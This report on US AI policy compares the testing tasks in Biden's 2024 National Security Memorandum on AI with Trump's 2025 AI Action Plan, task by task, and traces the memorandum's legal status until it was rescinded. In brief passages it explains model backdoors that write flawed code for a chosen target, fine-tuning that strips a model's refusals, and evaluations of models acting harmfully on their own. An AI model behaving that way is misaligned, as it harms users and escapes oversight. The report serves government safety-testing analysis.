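# How much of the 2024 US National Security Memorandum on AI survived in the 2025 AI Action Plan

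## The two documents and the agencies they name

Since 2023 the US federal government has been building a system to test commercial AI models for capabilities that could contribute to mass-casualty attacks, including cyberattacks on vital systems and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. President Joe Biden set out the system most fully in a National Security Memorandum, NSM-25, signed on 24 October 2024. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump's White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Trump had already revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, but the plan has a section on evaluating AI models for much the same dangers. This report examines whether the testing system outlasted the change of president and, if so, in what form.

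### Orders and recommendations

The two texts are awkward to compare, because Biden issued orders and Trump's White House made recommendations.

Biden commissioned the memorandum a year before he signed it, in section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110, his broad AI order of 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The memorandum ran to nearly 40 pages, plus a classified annex. *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged it by far the most comprehensive statement of US national security policy on AI up to that point. Most of it covers other matters, including visas for engineers, electricity for data centres, and the use of AI by soldiers and spies. The system for testing models for weapons risks takes up one part, section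 3.3.

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) sets out what named agencies "shall" do and usually by when. The Commerce Department, for example, had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release. A memorandum of this kind binds federal agencies but nobody else, and its closing provisions give outsiders no right to enforce it in court. Agencies also had to work within existing law and whatever money Congress provided. They had to report back to the president through the national security adviser, but how well this held them to the deadlines depended on the president's interest in the reports. Biden left office 88 days after signing, and the earliest deadline in the testing section was 120 days, so every dated task in that section came due under Trump.

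Biden described the classified annex as covering "additional sensitive national security issues", including adversaries' use of AI. Nobody without a clearance can check whether it held further testing tasks.

The plan came out of Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January 2025. Section 4 gave his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security 180 days to submit the plan (*15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, in the legal database CounselStack). The White House science office led the drafting and received more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's hearing briefing, *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026).

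In AGORA's online archive copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the text falls under thirty headings, from permits for data centres to deepfakes in court. One heading covers national security risks in frontier models and lists four "Recommended Policy Actions", the label used throughout the plan. None of the four has a deadline or requires a report to the president, and an official who ignored them would not be disobeying an order. However, the president whose staff wrote them was in office and could press agencies through budgets and appointments, while the president who issued the memorandum had left office by July 2025.

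### Frontier models and how agencies test them

An AI model is software that learns its abilities from very large amounts of data, whereas a conventional program follows rules that people wrote. Until about 2022, most of the models that interested defence officials did one job, such as recognising faces. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can do many different jobs, and CSIS treats this breadth as their distinguishing feature. Biden defined a "frontier AI model" as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance", as measured by widely accepted public benchmarks (standardised tests) or similar assessments.

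That definition has no fixed threshold. A model at the frontier in October 2024 is well behind it now, and officials learn little about next year's models from a reassuring result on this year's. An agency therefore has to keep the staff, equipment and company cooperation it needs to test models for as long as developers keep improving them.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, or can help a person do. In a cyber evaluation, testers might give the model a program with a hidden flaw, or a practice computer network, and measure how far it gets towards breaking in. For biological or chemical weapons, they might ask it laboratory troubleshooting questions and have specialists judge whether the answers would help a novice. Biden also wanted tests of system autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act harmfully on its own or to develop and deploy other models that could do so.

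The most concrete description of such testing in either document concerns nuclear and radiological risk. Biden told the Energy Department to create and regularly update automated evaluations (sets of questions or tasks that a computer can run and score) and to build an interface for red-teaming, in which human experts probe the model by hand as an attacker would. The department had 30 days to complete a first evaluation after receiving a model at a suitable level of classification. It was to test the model more or less as it arrived and, where appropriate, again after fine-tuning (extra training) or other changes that might improve its performance.

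The altered versions matter because developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. Someone who stole a model could train it to stop refusing, as could someone who downloaded an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that encode what it learned.

Someone using a model that scores well on such a test would still need materials, equipment and practical skill to build a weapon, and officials have to estimate how much difference the model's answers would make.

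### Why some tests are secret

An examiner marking a model's answer about bomb design needs the right answer, which in the nuclear field is often "restricted data", the legal category for secret information about nuclear weapons. The questions are sensitive too, because a list of what worries the examiners would help someone building a weapon. A model might also piece together secret information from open sources without having seen a secret document. Biden asked the Energy Department to recommend corrective action if its evaluations turned up anything it had to protect under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

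For chemical and biological threats, the 2024 memorandum called for a roadmap before any programme of classified tests. The planners were to consider, among other things, how to keep others from mistaking the evaluations for work on offensive weapons. To outsiders, a laboratory testing whether a model can improve a pathogen may seem to be trying to improve one itself.

The methods and results of classified programmes are secret, so it is hard for outsiders to tell an active programme from a dormant one. This makes it harder to judge what survived.

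### Why companies take part

Neither president claimed a power in these documents to make companies submit their models, so an agency that wants to examine a company's model before its release has to ask. Biden repeatedly used the word "voluntary" in the testing section and made the first round of tests "subject to private sector cooperation". His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a speech that CSIS quotes, "Private companies are leading the development of AI, not the government."

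A senior Biden official told reporters and analysts when the memorandum came out that Commerce's testing body already had voluntary agreements with some companies to test new systems before release. In return, under the memorandum, Commerce was to share its findings and any suitable fixes with developers before they released the model. Classified testers can also draw on threat information that a company doesn't have. The government is a large potential customer too, which presumably encourages companies to cooperate.

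Trump kept participation voluntary, at least on paper. In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which set up an arrangement for early government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly rules out using that arrangement to create mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models. A company can therefore still decline or offer less access than the testers want.

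### The agencies

Most of the work falls to a handful of bodies:

- The Commerce centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leads unclassified testing and is the AI companies' main point of contact in government.
- The AI Security Center belongs to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, and Biden assigned it classified tests of whether models could speed up offensive cyber operations.
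- The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the arm of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, took the lead on nuclear and radiological risk, which Biden kept out of Commerce's hands.
- The Department of Homeland Security contributes threat information and expertise on chemical and biological risks, and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, helps to apply Commerce's guidance to critical infrastructure.
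- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the science office that drafted the plan, also oversees its implementation; in the memorandum's testing section it had only a small role, on guidance for computer-based biological and chemical research.

The AI Action Plan's section on frontier-model risks gives a named leading role only to the Commerce Department's center. It doesn't name the NSA's center or the NNSA, but it does call for collaboration with "other agencies with relevant expertise in CBRNE and cyber risks" (the E added to CBRN stands for explosives).

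The Commerce centre has had three names. Biden's Commerce Department founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). On 3 June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the government-technology news site MeriTalk reported in *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. On its web page, NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

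The latest name evidently follows from an order of 29 September 2026, in which Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the legal definition did not change. When NIST now refers to evaluations of "SI systems", it means what it meant by AI systems a year earlier. The page still lists a 2026 assessment of a Chinese model under the name CAISI.

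### October 2023 to late 2026

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110 and in it commissions the memorandum. Commerce sets up the AI Safety Institute in the same year.
- 24 October 2024: Biden signs the memorandum.
- January 2025: Trump takes office, revokes Executive Order 14110 and, on 23 January, orders the plan. He leaves the memorandum in place for the time being.
- 3 June 2025: Lutnick renames the institute CAISI.
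- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes the plan.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409. He orders a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before developers release them to other trusted partners.
- June 2026, a few days after that order: Trump rescinds and replaces the memorandum through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).
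- 29 September 2026: Trump orders the change of vocabulary to "super intelligence", and the Commerce centre goes on to take its third name.

In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, written three months after the two June 2026 directives appeared, the arms-control writer Michael Klare (2026) sees them as a turn towards a "more cautious, custodial stance", after a period in which Trump had given AI companies a fairly free hand. His reading fits the cyber provisions well. It fits biological and nuclear testing less well, because the June order sets up benchmarking only for cyber capabilities and the replacement memorandum deals mainly with the government's own use of AI. One part of the system may therefore have grown while another shrank.

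Judging how much survived therefore takes several steps. The first is to compare the wording of the two documents to see which of the memorandum's testing tasks reappear in the plan. The second is to check legal force, because a task missing from the plan could still bind an agency until Trump rescinded the order behind it. The third is to check each programme's record to see whether anyone ran the tests, since agencies sometimes neglect what a president has ordered and continue work that no president has requested. The last is to examine money, staff and openness, which determine whether an agency can keep testing as the models change and whether anyone outside government can tell.

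## Comparing the two texts task by task

The relevant passages are short enough to compare side by side. In the memorandum, Biden assigned the testing work in subsections 3.3(c) and 3.3(e) to (g). In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the relevant passages are the last two sections, one on evaluating national security risks in frontier models and one on biosecurity, which together fill about a page.

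Biden assigned nineteen testing tasks, counting each clause that tells someone to do a distinct thing as one task. Six went to the Commerce centre, six concern mainly cyber and nuclear risks, and seven concern chemical and biological risks. Another reader could reach a different total. The clause on using supercomputers for biosecurity counts once here although it lists five separate efforts, while the nuclear clause counts three times because it orders a testing capability, a first round of evaluations and a yearly report. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, found more than 80 compulsory assignments in the whole memorandum, so the testing tasks make up less than a quarter of the total.

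The plan has seven bullets under its two headings. Four of them, under frontier models, recommend that agencies:

- evaluate frontier systems for national security risks in partnership with their developers;
- examine adversaries' AI systems for security flaws and foreign influence;
- recruit leading AI researchers;
- build national security evaluations and keep them up to date.

Under biosecurity, the Action Plan recommends requiring federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and getting those suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. The third biosecurity bullet repeats, word for word, the recommendation to build evaluations and keep them up to date. The drafters may have repeated it so that biosecurity officials would see it, or by mistake. There are six distinct recommendations, and none has a date.

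### The nineteen tasks

The table pairs each task with its closest match in the plan, even if the match is under a different heading. "Doubtful" means that the recommendation covers a similar subject but may not serve the same purpose.

| Clause | Task in the memorandum | Agency | Deadline | Nearest match in the plan | Same function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3(c) | Build a lasting capability to lead voluntary, unclassified testing before release | Commerce centre | None | Commerce centre leads evaluation of frontier systems with developers | Yes |
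| (e)(i) | Test at least two frontier models before release | Commerce centre | 180 days: 22 April 2025 | The same recommendation, with no number of models | Yes |
| (e)(ii) | Issue guidance to developers on testing and managing risks | Commerce centre | 180 days: 22 April 2025 | NIST guidelines for federal agencies' own evaluations | Doubtful |
| (e)(iii) | Develop or recommend benchmarks for science, mathematics, coding and reasoning | Commerce centre | 180 days: 22 April 2025 | NIST and others develop the science of measuring models | Yes |
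| (e)(iv) | Tell developers when an agency finds that a model could seriously harm public safety | Commerce centre | None | Agencies share known AI vulnerabilities with companies | Doubtful |
| (e)(v) | Report findings to the president, then at least yearly | Commerce centre | 270 days: 21 July 2025 | None | No |
| (f)(i) | Send test results to the Commerce centre within 30 days of each test | All agencies that test or fund tests | No fixed date | Meetings twice a year on how to build evaluations | Doubtful |
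| (f)(ii) | Build rapid classified testing for offensive cyber capability | NSA | 120 days: 21 February 2025 | Agencies with cyber expertise help the Commerce centre | Yes |
| (f)(iii) | Build rapid testing for nuclear and radiological risks | Energy (NNSA) | 120 days: 21 February 2025 | Agencies with CBRNE expertise help the Commerce centre | Yes |
| (f)(iii)(A) | Complete first nuclear evaluations, within 30 days of receiving a model | Energy | 180 days: 22 April 2025 | The same recommendation | Yes |
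| (f)(iii)(B) | Report nuclear findings to the president, then at least yearly | Energy | 270 days: 21 July 2025 | None | No |
| (f)(iv) | Help apply Commerce guidance to critical infrastructure | Homeland Security (CISA) | Ongoing | Homeland Security issues guidance on AI vulnerabilities and sets up a centre for sharing threat information | Yes |
| (g)(i)(A) | Draw up a roadmap for classified chemical and biological evaluations | Energy, Homeland Security, Commerce centre | 210 days: 22 May 2025 | Build and update evaluations, with no roadmap | Doubtful |
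| (g)(i)(B) | Supply expertise and threat information for those evaluations | Homeland Security | Ongoing | Agencies with CBRNE expertise help the Commerce centre | Yes |
| (g)(i)(C) | Start a pilot with facilities for classified chemical and biological tests | Energy | 270 days: 21 July 2025 | More classified computing for agencies in general | Doubtful |
| (g)(ii) | Use supercomputers and AI to strengthen biosecurity, including DNA-order screening | Defense, Health, Energy, Homeland Security, National Science Foundation and others | 240 days: 21 June 2025 | Compulsory use of screened suppliers; data sharing between suppliers | Yes |
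| (g)(iii) | Follow Commerce's safety guidance when developing public biological or chemical models | Agencies that develop such models | After the guidance appears | None | No |
| (g)(iv) | Convene universities and publishers to agree standards for publishing risky models and data | National Science Foundation | 180 days: 22 April 2025 | None | No |
| (g)(v) | Write guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research | White House science office, National Security Council staff and pandemic office | 540 days: 17 April 2026 | None | No |

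Biden's memorandum gave Homeland Security a smaller role in biology than Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2024) described in *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government’s Role in AI Development*. They presented the department, working with other agencies, as responsible for chemical and biological threats. Biden had it write the roadmap jointly with Energy and Commerce and advise on the tests, and he assigned the classified facilities to Energy.

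The score depends on the doubtful rows. The Action Plan recommends that NIST publish guidelines for federal agencies to use in evaluating the AI systems they run. Developers could learn from these guidelines, but the memorandum called for a document written for developers. The plan's twice-yearly meetings would let agencies and researchers compare ways of building evaluations, while the memorandum required agencies to hand over the results.

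The word "vulnerability" makes the row on warning developers hard to compare. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker interfere with an AI system, for instance by corrupting the data it learns from. Biden was concerned with a model that is dangerous because it works well, such as one that gives competent advice on making a nerve agent. A government channel for reporting flaws could also carry warnings about such a model, but the White House didn't describe that use.

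On classified chemical and biological testing, the plan makes a general recommendation to build evaluations and, under a separate heading on secure data centres, recommends that agencies adopt more classified computing. The Department of Energy could use both to justify a test facility, but neither would require it to build one.

The row on publishing standards is a clear "no". The 2024 memorandum called for scientific publishers and universities to agree on how to handle biological models and data that could help someone do harm. In its section on AI-enabled science, the AI Action Plan instead recommends rewarding researchers who release datasets, and requiring federally funded researchers to disclose the "non-proprietary, non-sensitive" datasets that AI models use in their work. The word "non-sensitive" leaves room to withhold dangerous data, but the plan doesn't assign anyone to decide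 which data are dangerous.

### How the deadlines fell

Biden's memorandum set its deadlines in days from its signature on 24 October 2024. The 120-day tasks were due on 21 February 2025, a month after Trump took office. The 180-day tasks were due on 22 April and the 270-day tasks on 21 July.

Thirteen of the nineteen tasks had fixed deadlines. Two were due on 21 February 2025, five on 22 April, one on 22 May, one on 21 June and three on 21 July. The last, guidance on biological and chemical research done by computer, was due on 17 April 2026. The other six were continuing duties or depended on another event. For example, an agency had 30 days to share results after finishing a test.

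Trump's officials inherited all thirteen deadlines, and twelve had passed when the White House published the plan on 23 July 2025, three of them by only two days. This makes the plan's omissions harder to interpret. The plan may leave out the roadmap assigned to Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce because they had already written it by May, or because nobody had written it and nobody wanted it.

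That excuse doesn't work for the two yearly reports to the president. An agency that delivered its first report on the last permitted day would have owed the next by 21 July 2026, about six weeks after Trump rescinded the memorandum. The memorandum may therefore have required only one report from each of the two agencies, although Biden evidently meant the reports to continue for years. The excuse also doesn't work for the 540-day guidance, which wasn't due until nine months after the plan came out.

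The schedule was awkward because Commerce had to test two models by the same day it had to publish guidance on how to test models, and the NSA and Energy had to have their own testing capabilities ready two months before that. Roll Call's *Biden’s AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024) quoted one commentator who thought it "reasonable to question exactly how these two timelines will sync up". Two further tasks, CISA's work with critical infrastructure and the rule for agencies that build biological models, also relied on guidance from Commerce, so a delay to that guidance would have held up work in several other places.

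### Strict and loose scores

Under a strict test, a task survives if the plan keeps its function, named agency and deadline. If Biden set no deadline, keeping the function and agency is enough. Under a loose test, a task survives if the same function appears anywhere in the plan.

| Group | Tasks | Strict | Loose, clear matches | Loose, with doubtful matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
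| Cyber and nuclear | 6 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Chemical and biological | 7 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **19** | **1** | **9** | **14** |

Under the strict rule, the only task that survived is the Commerce centre's standing role as leader of unclassified testing. Some readers might reject even that, because the Action Plan doesn't specify that the testing should happen before release. Depending on the rule, about a twentieth, nearly half or almost three-quarters of the tasks survived.

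Both rules are biased. The thirteen dated tasks automatically fail the strict test because nothing under the plan's two headings has a date. If the White House had copied all nineteen of Biden's tasks into the plan with the same agencies but no deadlines, the strict score would still have been only six. The strict score therefore largely reflects the fact that the memorandum is an order and the plan is a set of recommendations.

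The loose score overstates how much survived. Six of its nine clear matches rest on one 32-word bullet, in which the White House recommended that the Commerce centre evaluate frontier systems with help from agencies that have expertise in CBRNE and cyber risks. The bullet is counted as a match for the NSA's classified cyber tests, both of Energy's nuclear testing tasks, Homeland Security's advice on biology and two of Commerce's own tasks. It does not mention secrecy, so a reader who thinks classification is essential to the NSA and Homeland Security tasks would remove both, reducing the loose score to seven.

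Requiring the same agency to be in charge removes the most tasks. Even when the function only has to match loosely, five of the nine clear matches fail this condition because the plan names no agency for the work or names a different one. The four that pass are three of Commerce's tasks and Homeland Security's work with critical infrastructure. Adding the deadline removes two of Commerce's three. Homeland Security's task fails the strict test on function because the department would write its own guidance under the plan, whereas under Biden's memorandum it was to apply Commerce's.

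The missing agency names are therefore a greater loss than the missing dates, and they probably matter more in practice, since most of the dates had passed. An NSA official who wanted money for cyber testing in August 2025 could cite the White House's wish for "other agencies" to help, whereas Biden's memorandum had named the NSA. Four out of nineteen is the most useful of these figures for anyone asking which agency would be accountable for a test that never happened.

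The loose score does explain why early readers saw so much overlap. In *On AI security risks, US plan shows overlap between Trump, Biden*, published two days after the plan, Whitford (2025) found "a certain continuity between the administrations", particularly in studying and testing advanced models. That is fair as a description of the subject matter.

### Whether silence amounts to repeal

All these scores treat the plan as a replacement for the memorandum, but the memorandum stayed in force for more than ten months after the plan appeared. During that time, agencies were still under Biden's order to carry out the tasks that the plan omits.

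The standard legal view is that a presidential directive has the same legal effect as an executive order, whatever its title. Unless its text provides otherwise, it remains in effect after a change of administration until a president takes further action. Randolph Moss reached these conclusions for President Clinton's White House in *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch from inside the Justice Department. One of Moss's examples resembles Biden's position. In November 1976, two months before leaving office, Gerald Ford signed a directive on federal energy management for the 1977 fiscal year, most of which fell under his successor.

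The plan is a poor candidate for "further action" of this sort. Its introduction, signed by Trump's advisers Michael Kratsios (science), David Sacks (AI and cryptocurrency) and Marco Rubio (national security), describes its contents as policy recommendations. The plan notes that Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 but doesn't say the same of the memorandum. It also recommends that the budget office work with agencies to find and repeal "memoranda", among other documents, that needlessly hinder AI, so it evidently treats any such repeal as work still to come.

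A serious argument on the other side comes from an episode in the 1960s. In January 1967 Lyndon Johnson signed a memorandum restricting the use of lie detectors in federal agencies. His staff held it back, and archivists later found a copy in his files. The Department of Justice's *Status of Presidential Memorandum on Use of the Polygraph* (2009) records that in June 1968 Johnson approved instructions for John Macy, the head of the Civil Service Commission, to tell Congress that the executive branch had not settled on any government-wide policy. The department's lawyers concluded that Johnson had never issued the memorandum, and that even if it had taken effect when he signed it, his later directions to subordinates were enough to revoke it.

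On that reasoning, a president can end an order without a formal document, through instructions that the public may not see for forty years. Before Trump had decided what to do with the memorandum, Shaw suggested that Trump might informally tell national security agency heads to stop or change parts of the work. If Trump or his staff told the NSA in 2025 to drop its cyber tests, the order may have stopped applying to the NSA then.

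But the Johnson case depends on directions that were hard to reconcile with the earlier memorandum. A president can't easily maintain that a policy exists after having his official tell Congress that it doesn't. The plan contains no such direct conflict with the memorandum. In a separate opinion about conflicting statutes, the Office of Legal Counsel relied on the courts' rule that "repeals by implication are not favored". Under that rule, an older law gives way only if it can't be reconciled with the newer one or there is other evidence that lawmakers meant to repeal it. The rule governs acts of Congress and applies here only by analogy, though the analogy is natural. The NSA could run secret tests under the memorandum and help the Commerce centre under the plan without disobeying either document.

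The two texts come closest to a real conflict on nuclear risk. Biden's memorandum gave the lead to the Energy Department, whereas the plan gives the Commerce centre the lead on all CBRNE risks. Commerce could still coordinate while Energy ran the tests, and this would be hard to avoid because the tests use secret weapons data that Energy controls.

Trump explicitly replaced the memorandum in June 2026, with an order in which the White House used the phrase "rescinds and replaces". That clause would have been largely unnecessary if the plan had already repealed the memorandum. The plan's silence on a task is therefore better read as a sign that the White House no longer cared to ask for it than as a repeal.

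### What the White House left out

The largest gap in the plan's evaluation section is system autonomy. The AI Action Plan mentions neither models that act harmfully on their own nor models that develop other dangerous models. Its list of dangers begins with "such as", so the Commerce centre could add autonomy without going against the plan, and the introduction calls for monitoring of "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". A tester who already wanted to study autonomy could cite those words as some justification. But such tests usually need their own set-up, typically a closed computer environment where a model can work with software tools for hours, and an agency is less likely to pay for one if nobody has asked for it.

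The plan dropped civil rights as well. Under the memorandum, Commerce's unclassified testing was also to cover, where appropriate, privacy, discrimination and bias, freedom of expression, and the safety of individuals and groups. Shaw had predicted in January 2025 that provisions on bias and discrimination would be the first to go, and that the voluntary testing provisions might survive because they placed no obligations on companies. Both predictions fit the plan's wording well. Free expression reappeared in a changed form under another heading, where the White House recommended buying AI only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias" and having the Commerce centre check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

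Dropping the two yearly reports removes one way for test results to reach the president. Commerce and Energy had to use them to summarise the results, say whether anything needed fixing, and assess whether the testing methods were good enough. They would therefore have had to tell the president if their own tests were weak. The plan recommends improving the science of evaluation but does not require anyone to report a bad result upwards.

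The guidance for developers was to cover five topics:

- how to measure capabilities relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks;
- what to do about social harms such as harassment and impersonation;
- how to design safeguards against misuse;
- how to check that the safeguards work;
- how to manage risk throughout a model's life.

The measurement topic has a rough equivalent in the plan, which calls for a NIST-run consortium to work on new metrics. The plan's evaluation section doesn't mention safeguards. Elsewhere, the plan mentions NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance for organisations, only to recommend that NIST delete the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

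The National Security Memorandum repeatedly specified testing before release, which left developers time to make fixes. The AI Action Plan recommends evaluation "in partnership with frontier AI developers" but sets no time for it, a smaller omission that could have large effects. An agency could follow that recommendation by testing a model that was already on sale. The results would still inform the government, but they would come too late to change what the public could use on the first day. For an open-weight model, they would come too late altogether, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

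### What it added

Explosives are the simplest addition. Homemade bombs are far more common than the other weapons on the list, and the agencies that check models' answers for dangerous chemistry could probably check for explosives too without much new equipment.

The larger change is in whose models the government examines. Biden's clauses cover frontier models in general, with no separate category for foreign systems, and mostly suit American companies because they rely on developers' voluntary cooperation. The Action Plan gives adversaries' systems their own bullet. It would have the Commerce centre and the national security agencies check such systems for security vulnerabilities, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" wherever Americans use them, especially in critical infrastructure. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular signal triggers it. For example,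 a model might write sound code for most customers and flawed code for a chosen target. The plan also calls for assessments of how capable American and adversary systems are, how widely people have adopted foreign ones, and how the international competition stands.

The weapons tests in the memorandum are capability evaluations that measure how much help a model gives a malicious user. A search for backdoors is designed for cases where the user is innocent and the developer may be hostile. If the model is open-weight, as many leading Chinese models are, testers don't need the developer's cooperation because they can download the model and examine it for as long as they like.

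The White House also gave a new reason for testing American frontier models, arguing that because the United States leads in AI, the dangers in these models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. Under the memorandum, Commerce tested a model partly so that its developer could fix it before release. Under the plan, testing also helps predict the dangers of adversaries' models, which would make it worth doing even if the developer changed nothing. This gives officials who dislike regulation a reason to keep testing. It also weakens the case for spending effort on fixes, since fixing an American model doesn't make the Chinese model that follows it any safer.

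In one bullet, the Action Plan asks agencies to recruit leading AI researchers, and names NIST, the Commerce centre, Energy, Defense and the intelligence agencies. The Biden memorandum covers hiring in a different part, so its testing section has no matching task.

On biosecurity, the Action Plan was tougher than Biden's memorandum in one respect. Biden had asked agencies to support better screening tools, including algorithms that spot dangerous sequences in orders for synthetic DNA. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen both the sequence and the customer, and it would replace voluntary promises with enforcement. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, from the law firm Steptoe, identifies two gaps: how the rule would deal with suppliers outside the United States, and whether it would cover the privately funded work of an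 institution that also takes federal money. Such screening makes it harder for someone who has already had a model's help to get the material they need, but it doesn't show the government what a model can do.

The vocabulary changed as well. Steptoe's lawyers observed that the phrase "AI safety" appears nowhere in the plan, although experts in that field would recognise many of its concepts. Biden's memorandum listed its testing tasks under managing risks to "AI Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness", while the plan lists its own in the section on international diplomacy and security, between export controls and biosecurity.

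### Research on how models work

Subsection 3.3(h) of the memorandum, which falls outside the nineteen tasks, covers research. Biden told eight bodies, including the Departments of Defense, Commerce and Energy, the NSA and the National Science Foundation, to prioritise research on making AI safe and trustworthy, and separately on making it secure, robust and reliable. His suggested topics included interpretability (working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer), formal methods (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified), privacy, human-AI interaction, and detecting synthetic images and video. He set no deadline, put nobody in charge and created no programme. Parrish and colleagues noted that he also left "AI trustworthiness" undefined, which gave each agency some freedom to decide what it was researching.

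The plan is more specific on this subject. Under a heading on interpretability, control and robustness, it recommends a technology programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, in collaboration with the Commerce centre and the National Science Foundation. It also calls for these topics to have priority in the next national AI research strategy, and for a hackathon where academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security flaws. Adding the two research clauses to the table would raise the clear loose matches from nine out of nineteen to eleven out of twenty-one.

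Outside groups that worry about AI risk liked the passage. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, expected all three recommendations to help secure frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, described the call for investment in this research as "at the heart" of the plan. That description is generous, because the passage contains only three of the plan's several dozen bullets, and none of the three has a budget.

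The memorandum and the plan give different reasons for the research. The memorandum treats it as part of a general effort to understand and reduce harm, including harm to civil liberties. The plan argues that developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes it risky to use one in defence or anywhere else that lives are at stake. Much of the laboratory work would be the same for either purpose. The difference is more likely to show in peripheral topics. The plan's passage leaves out formal methods, privacy and human interaction with AI, and the plan discusses synthetic media separately, under a heading about fake evidence in court.

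In the June 2026 order that replaced the memorandum, Trump made part of this recommendation an instruction. He told agencies to prioritise research on AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable "in fulfillment of mission requirements", so the research now has to serve the government's own use of AI. The list no longer includes interpretability, but the order defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour, which would be difficult without some understanding of its internal workings.

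## How long the memorandum stayed in force

The memorandum was in force for 589 days, from 24 October 2024 to 5 June 2026, and Trump was president for 501 of those days. He rescinded it seven weeks after its last testing deadline, so the rescission can't explain any first test or report that never appeared.

### Three ways to end a memorandum

A president can revoke, replace or modify a predecessor's memorandum without permission from Congress, as Shaw explained in January 2025. He can rescind the whole document through a new memorandum or an executive order, repeal only particular clauses, or leave the text alone while his staff tell agencies to stop working on parts of it.

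Rescissions and amendments usually come with a dated public document. Quiet non-enforcement may leave no public trace, and clear enough instructions might even end the duty, as in the Johnson polygraph case.

Trump eventually rescinded the memorandum in full. In the sixteen months before that, he had ordered reviews that covered it but announced no decision about it.

### The reviews of January 2025

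On his first day in office, Trump signed *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, which the Federal Register (2025) published a week later. It revoked dozens of Biden's executive orders, including Executive Order 14110, and several presidential memoranda, but not the AI memorandum. One of the revoked memoranda was six days old and had itself revoked a national security directive from Trump's first term, so the drafters were willing to revoke national security documents on day one.

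Trump told his national security adviser to review every national security memorandum issued under Biden, including the one on AI, and to recommend within 45 days, by 6 March 2025, which ones to rescind.

The revocation of Executive Order 14110 is a weak basis for arguing that the memorandum also lapsed. The memorandum's opening section, in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), describes it as fulfilling subsection 4.8 of that order. But subsection 4.8 directed officials to draft a memorandum, and once Biden signed it, its instructions rested on his own authority over the agencies.

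The revocation did weaken some individual tasks. The White House's official text of the memorandum required CISA to "continue to fulfill its responsibilities" under an earlier memorandum on critical infrastructure and section 4 of the revoked order. After 20 January, only the earlier memorandum remained. Commerce's guidance for developers was meant to build on guidelines issued under the same order, and the work on publishing standards was meant to advance the aims of two more of its subsections. Officials could still do all of this, but they had one less source of authority to cite. The revoked order had also used the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI companies, and the memorandum contained no power to compel companies that could replace this requirement.

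Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), followed three days later. It directed three White House advisers to review everything done "pursuant to" the old order and identify anything that might conflict with a new policy of "global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those agency actions, or propose doing so.

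The remedy in Executive Order 14179 doesn't fit a presidential memorandum very well, because a cabinet secretary can't rescind a document that a president signed and could at most propose that the president do it. But a secretary could suspend the department's own testing work under the memorandum, and the order didn't require anyone to announce the suspension. The order therefore let agencies lawfully stop enforcing the memorandum without any change to its text.

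The same order called for revising two budget office documents on how agencies use and buy AI within 60 days. Again, the memorandum wasn't one of them. FedScoop reported at the time that the status of some work begun under Biden was uncertain, citing a National Science Foundation pilot that gives researchers access to computing power. The memorandum had directed the foundation to keep using that pilot.

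### Evidence that it was still in place

The clearest contemporary statement comes from April 2025, a month after the national security adviser's recommendations were due. In the Just Security podcast *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* (2025), host Brianna Rosen described the memorandum as "still in place". Her guest Joshua Geltzer, a former legal adviser to Biden's National Security Council, thought that the review of work flowing from Executive Order 14110 presumably covered the memorandum, and that everyone was waiting to see the result. Neither claimed to know whether agencies were still carrying out the testing tasks.

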